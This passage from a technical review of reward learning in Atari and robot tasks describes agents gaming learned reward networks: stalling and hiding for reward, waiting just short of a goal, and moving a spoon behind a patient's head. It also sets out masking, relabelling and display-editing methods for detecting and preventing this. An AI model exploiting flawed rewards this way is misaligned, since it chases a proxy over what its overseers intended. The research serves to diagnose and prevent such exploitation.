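To remove the effect of length, the researchers cut that player's games and those of two others to 2,000 steps. The final version of Bayesian REX predicted a return of 28.8 for the stalling player and 36.7 for a player trained on the true reward, which scored 2,135.2. It predicted 68.1 for a player trained on Bayesian REX's own reward, which scored only 649.4. The stalling player correctly came last, but the other two were in the wrong order, so length was not the reward's only fault.

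A similar comparison used Space Invaders games in which one of the researchers played in different styles. The table gives five of the eight.

| Style | True score | Steps | Predicted return, whole game | Predicted return, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
| Shoots aliens in two columns only | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Fires rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
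| Fires but avoids hitting aliens | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 30.0 |
| Hides behind a barrier | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 32.4 |

Over whole games, hiding earned more reward than two styles that killed aliens. Over the first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring styles earned the most reward, but hiding still earned 68 per cent as much as good play. A player that hid for long enough would therefore earn more than one that played well and died.

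Cutting the games to the same length removes the advantage of a longer sum, but worn barriers or missing aliens on the screen can still show how much time has passed. The cut also affects only the evaluation, and games in training still end when the player dies.

### Fixed-length episodes

The seals library changes the training environment instead. Its user guide lists episode boundaries and the on-screen score as side channels that can reveal the reward. The library gives its Atari games constant-length episodes and, according to its release notes (HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*), added score masking to seven Atari environments, so a researcher can remove both side channels at once.

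The seals source code contains two ways to hide the end of a game, and they affect the reward for survival differently. One starts a new game immediately without signaling that the old one ended, so dying no longer stops the player from earning reward. In a fixed episode of 3,000 steps, the good player from the earlier example could then play three games of 1,000 steps at 0.9 per step and earn 2,700, while the dull player would still earn 1,500.

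The other method holds the player in a final state, which by default gives a reward of 0 and repeats the last picture. If the player receives that 0, the good player earns 900 in the same 3,000 steps, and surviving longer again yields the higher total. If the reward network rates the repeated picture instead, the reward after death depends on that rating. For example, a network that rewarded missing bricks would keep rewarding them.

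Automatic restarts don't remove every reason to survive. A new game resets the progress cues, so dying still loses reward if the network rewards progress. Constant-length episodes also don't change T-REX's sampling rule, which still links later observations with better play. The library includes no results, but its environments would allow a direct test on Pong. Researchers could train two players on the same T-REX reward, one with ordinary episodes and one with automatic restarts. If both still prolonged their rallies, the cause would be the learned reward rather than how episodes end.

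## Beyond masks: fresh labels, object filters and altered screens

A mask removes only the cues that a researcher thought to cover. To deal with the rest, people can keep labelling new play while the agent trains, software can blank out everything on the screen except the objects it detects, and researchers can edit a display to see whether the reward network's output changes. Most of the evidence on object filters and edited screens comes from game-playing agents rather than reward networks.

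### The frozen-model experiment

Ibarz and colleagues normally trained the reward network and the player together. The player trained for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After each round, a program compared pairs of new clips using the true score, and the reward network trained on all the labels collected so far. In some runs, human raters replaced the program and labelled new clips about every 12 rounds. The labelling rate fell during training; the schedule works out to about 53 pairs after the first round and 5 after the last.

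In a separate experiment, the reward network from the best run in each game was frozen and used to train a new player from scratch. The new player did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward network should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed. If the player had simply failed to learn, the predicted reward would have been low too, so the player had learned to exploit the reward network.

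The score was blacked out throughout, so the reward network can't have used it. Ibarz and colleagues point to rewards that the network gave at slightly the wrong time. Each label covers a 25-step clip, so it doesn't specify when in the clip a reward was due. Suppose picking up a key should earn 1, but the network outputs 0.1 at each of the ten steps before the player reaches it. Any clip that contains the whole approach still totals 1, so the network ranks it correctly. But a player that stops just short of the key and waits there earns 0.1 per step, or 100 over 1,000 steps.

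Their plots of predicted against true reward fit this explanation, since the two rewards agreed better over 1,000 steps than over 25. The plots came from players that had already trained successfully, so they couldn't show how the network would rate a player that stopped short.

Continued labelling can close such a loophole. Once the player starts waiting by the key, clips of it waiting enter the pool. In the example, the network gives a clip of waiting a total of 2.5 and a clip of picking up the key a total of 1. The label favours the second clip, so the pair adds about 1.7 to the loss and pushes the network to lower its reward for waiting. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores fall temporarily while predicted reward rose during continued labelling, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models.

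Fresh labels can't correct a fault that comes from the labels themselves. Several such faults arose while labelling continued. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human rater penalised deaths, which the game's own score does not, and the player became passive. The rater also favoured clips where the player seemed to explore in a particular direction. This preference produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped players in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the rater's preference for hitting the ball over scoring sometimes made it worthwhile for the player to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart.

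### What freezing means for T-REX

Freezing the reward network doesn't always ruin the result. T-REX always trains its player on a frozen network, yet it beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. Ibarz and colleagues report severe damage from freezing in only three of nine games.

T-REX did score 0 in two of those three games, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge (Brown and colleagues did not test Private Eye). This may be a coincidence, since a player can score 0 either by exploiting the reward network or by never finding the behaviour that the network rewards. Plotting predicted reward and true return during training, as Ibarz and colleagues did, would distinguish the two explanations with almost no extra work. If predicted reward rises while true return stays at 0, the player is exploiting the reward network.

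Fresh labels would correct a network that rewards a high score on the screen, but not one that rewards changes in the score. Suppose a program labels each pair of clips by the points scored within them. The first network would soon make mistakes, because it would rank a clip that shows 500 and contains no hits above one that shows 20 and contains three. The second would match nearly every label, however many the program added. Continued labelling therefore doesn't remove the need to mask the score.

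T-REX ranks whole games, so researchers would have to add new information differently. They could record the trained player, place its games in the ranking and train the reward network again. One new game would add 12 comparisons to the original 66. In Enduro, for example, a player might drive a long way beside the last car without passing it. Ranking that game last would train the network against rewarding a high odometer reading alone. Bayesian REX's return bounds could help researchers choose which games to add, although the bounds did not flag the idle player in Seaquest.

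The extra work is modest for a game but not trivial. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, so their full set of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours. Their human raters mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs, which did little harm in most games but hurt performance considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Irrelevant inputs and missing examples

Simulated robot tasks give more controlled evidence on when removing a cue helps. In the reaching task that Tien and colleagues used, the true reward depends only on the distance between the arm's tip and the target, plus a penalty for large actions. The reward network received the joints' angles and speeds as inputs, although they don't affect the true reward. When the researchers removed these distractors a few at a time, the trained arm's performance improved almost linearly, and removing all of them improved it drastically.

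This supports masking in principle. The network had tens of thousands of comparisons from which it could have learned to ignore the distractors, but it still did better without them. Removing them improved accuracy on held-back comparisons only slightly, so that test would have given little sign of the problem.

A feeding task shows a fault that removing inputs can't fix. A robot had to bring a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in almost every training run it approached from the front. In those runs, rewarding a decrease in the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth looked the same as rewarding a decrease in distance. The network learned the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head. It succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, against 99 per cent for a robot trained on the true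 reward.

The network needs the spoon's position as input, so hiding it would make the task impossible. It also needs examples of a spoon behind the head. Tien and colleagues stress varied training data and methods that keep collecting feedback.

The bricks in Breakout pose a similar problem, because the network needs them as input but may reward gaps that were already there. Researchers could record some badly played games that start with a half-empty wall and rank them below good games that start with a full one. The number of missing bricks would then no longer predict the label, but hitting new bricks still would. The T-REX demonstrations all started with a full wall.

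### Separating displays from the playfield

A researcher can use software that identifies each object on the screen instead of drawing a mask by hand for each game. *OCAtari* describes every object by its category, position, size and colour, and some objects also have a value, such as the reading of an oxygen bar. One setting removes the score, lives and other display objects from the list.

OCAtari can find objects in two ways. The first is to search the picture for known colours in places where each object may appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the score have the same colour, so the program tells them apart by position. The second is to read the console's 128 bytes of memory, which is about 50 times faster on average. The memory method covered 44 games when the paper appeared. On seven of them, its F1 score, which combines missed objects and false detections, averaged 94 per cent.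 Two neural networks for discovering objects reached 31 and 77 per cent.

This would hide the score from a reward network without anyone having to measure the score's position. A researcher would still have to decide which displays to remove in each game, since some, such as Seaquest's oxygen meter, are useful to the player.

Progress cues would remain, and some might become easier to use. A convolutional network has to detect missing bricks in an image, whereas a network that receives a list of objects might only need to count the bricks.

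### Masking everything except objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, turned the usual mask around. Their method, OCCAM, blanks out the whole picture except for the objects that OCAtari detects. They tested several versions:

- Object masks keep each object's normal appearance on a blank background.
- Binary masks replace each object with a plain white box.
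- Class masks give every category of object its own shade.
- Planes put each category in a separate black-and-white picture.

They trained PPO players on 12 Atari games for 40 million frames, with three training runs per condition, and then tested them without further training on HackAtari's modified versions of the games. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores, which reduces the effect of unusually good or bad games.

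| Game and alteration | Full picture | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, original | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | −4.4 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| Boxing, original | 96.3 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Boxing, both boxers recoloured | −2.4 | 76.8 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
| Breakout, original | 290.3 | 323.8 | 360.0 | 379.7 |
| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 52.2 | 170.5 | 348.6 | 373.8 |
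| River Raid, original | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 7,954 |
| River Raid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,932 |

In the original games, the players did about as well or better with the masks. The masks also protected them from most colour changes, particularly the complete removal of colour.

Pong is the clearest case of a shortcut. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead. When the opponent stopped moving after its shot, the agent that saw the full screen lost, while the agent that saw object masks still won almost every point. This is surprising because the masks leave the opponent's paddle visible. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network on a plain background tends to use the ball because the ball touches the agent's own paddle, but they did not test this explanation separately.

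Two other results in the paper make the explanation less certain. A player that received only a list of object properties lost 21–0 to the motionless opponent, so removing the background alone isn't enough. A player trained with a different algorithm, C51, scored 18 with the full picture. Whether a player relies on the shortcut therefore depends on more than the mask. Results also varied considerably, with a 95 per cent interval of −2 to 20 for binary masks.

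Masks can also hide useful information. In River Raid, they hide the river banks, so players had to learn where the river goes from repeated play. These masked players scored well on the original course but lost almost two thirds of their points on a straight river, where the player with the full picture did much better. A reward network with the same masks might also have to infer hidden information from whatever correlates with it, such as which enemies appear at a certain point on the course.

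All these results come from agents trained on the true reward. A reward network trained on rankings would be more likely to rely on any object that records progress. OCCAM would hide an odometer only if the object detector left it out, so researchers would first need to turn off OCAtari's display objects. In Q*bert, binary masks would remove the second level's colours, but they would also remove the colour changes that earn points.

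### Editing the display while play stays the same

Researchers can also leave a display visible and test whether the reward network uses it. Michaud and colleagues tested this by removing the score, which shows that a network depends on the score but not what information it takes from it. Changing the number gives more information. The playfield stays the same, so any change in the network's output must come from the edit.

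Let $s_n$ be a recorded observation and $s_n^{(c)}$ the same observation with the display changed to $c$. The average effect over $N$ observations is

$$\Delta(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\hat{r}_\theta\!\left(s_n^{(c)}\right) - \hat{r}_\theta(s_n)\right].$$

Unlike an occlusion map, this shows whether a higher number raises or lowers the reward. Different edits to the four frames in an observation can distinguish the three ways of reading a score discussed earlier. The table shows what each network would do if the original display showed 4 in every frame.

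| Score in the four frames after the edit | Network that reads the level | Network that counts digits | Network that detects change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | Reward rises | No change | No change |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | Reward rises more | Reward rises | No change |
| 4, 4, 4, 5 | Reward may rise slightly | No change | Reward rises |

The same approach works for other displays. In Enduro, raising the odometer reading by the same amount in all four frames changes the total distance but not the apparent speed, while changing the differences between the readings alters the speed. In T-REX, the network could assign higher reward to having either more lives or fewer, and the sign of the effect when the lives display is changed would show which.

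A small effect on one observation can add up over a snippet. To measure how much the display matters for ranking, researchers could swap the displays between the two snippets in a pair. In the invented game from earlier, the better snippet shows 10 and the worse one shows 4. A network that uses only the level gives the correct order a probability of 0.998. After the swap, the probability falls to 0.002. A network that uses only the playfield would still give 0.998, and most real networks would probably fall in between.

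Because a network may respond to any unfamiliar mark, researchers should also edit a similar number of pixels in an unimportant part of the screen as a control and compare the effects. They should use scores that appear in the training games, since a score of 999 in Breakout would be far outside the training data. Even ordinary scores can create odd combinations, such as a score of 30 above an untouched wall. A consistent response would still show that the network uses the display, but the response might be larger or smaller in normal play.

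### Changing the picture or the game's memory

The simplest way to make these edits is to copy digits from one recorded frame and paste them into another before the software shrinks the picture, which guarantees that nothing else changes. Another way is to change the console's memory so that the game draws the new display itself. OCAtari includes a function for writing to memory, and *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) used such edits to create 50 variations of 16 games.

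Their examples show that memory edits need care. In Freeway, setting ten bytes to 0 turns all the cars black without changing the traffic. In Pong, two bytes hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but changing one of them does nothing because the game overwrites it at the next step. In Seaquest, keeping the oxygen level at 100 per cent changes the game as well as the display, because it fills the meter and stops the submarine from running out of air.

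To keep play fixed, a researcher could start two copies of the emulator from the same state, change the memory in one and send both the same actions for a few frames. Subtracting one picture from the other should then show differences only in the display. If objects in the playfield are also in different positions, the edit has changed more than the display.

HackAtari's Pong experiment also shows why such tests are useful. PPO players averaged 16.0 in the original game and −12.6 against the opponent that stands still. Players trained against that opponent averaged 18.1, so the altered game was not too hard to learn. Delfosse and colleagues point out that heat maps didn't reveal how the players used the opponent's paddle. The maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested that the players understood the game.

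Making a game easier can also expose a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a young kangaroo at the top, but can also earn points by punching monkeys. When the researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, average human scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200, while the PPO players' scores fell from 1,838 to 0. The PPO players had never learned to reach the top. Researchers could test a T-REX network in a similar way, using recordings of an altered game in which the cue it is suspected of relying on no longer goes with good play.

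### Measuring attention to a displayed score

Editing every display in every game takes time, so it helps to know which ones the network responds to. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured this in players by adding up the values of a heat map over each object. The main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the output among the units according to how much each contributed, until every pixel has a share. The attention to an object $o$ is

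$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\,R_o^{(k)}(x).$$

Here $X$ is a fixed set of 50 observations, and $S$ contains the units in the last hidden layer that together account for 90 per cent of the output. $R_k(x)$ is unit $k$'s share of the output, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the part of that unit's activity that comes from the object's pixels. Because $X$ stays the same throughout training, any change in $h(o)$ comes from the network.

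The researchers built their own version of Pong and tracked ten agents in each of three variants. The agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, the opponent's paddle and finally their own paddle. In Breakout, attention to the score and bricks also fell early in training, before the agents' results improved. Agents that learn from the true reward thus seem to attend less to the score once they find something more useful.

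A T-REX network might do the opposite, because the score helps it predict the rankings. Measuring $h(o)$ several times during T-REX's 30,000 training steps, with the score left visible, would show whether its attention to the score falls or grows.

The study also checked whether attention matched behaviour. In Breakout, recolouring the bricks ruined the play of DQN and its variant QR-DQN, which both attended strongly to the bricks. It had little effect on PPO and A2C, which attended to them less. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four players. Changing the number would have been a stronger test, because recolouring left the shape of the digits intact. When Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in Amidar, their player did worse.

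The percentages also depend on the method used to make the heat maps. Three other methods, including the blur that Michaud and colleagues used, placed more than 60 per cent of the attention in custom Pong on the background, which contains no objects. The researchers preferred relevance propagation partly because its heat maps concentrate on objects. A reading of 10 per cent for the odometer would therefore mean little by itself, but a rise during training, or a difference between two reward networks measured in the same way, would be a good reason to edit the odometer and test the effect.
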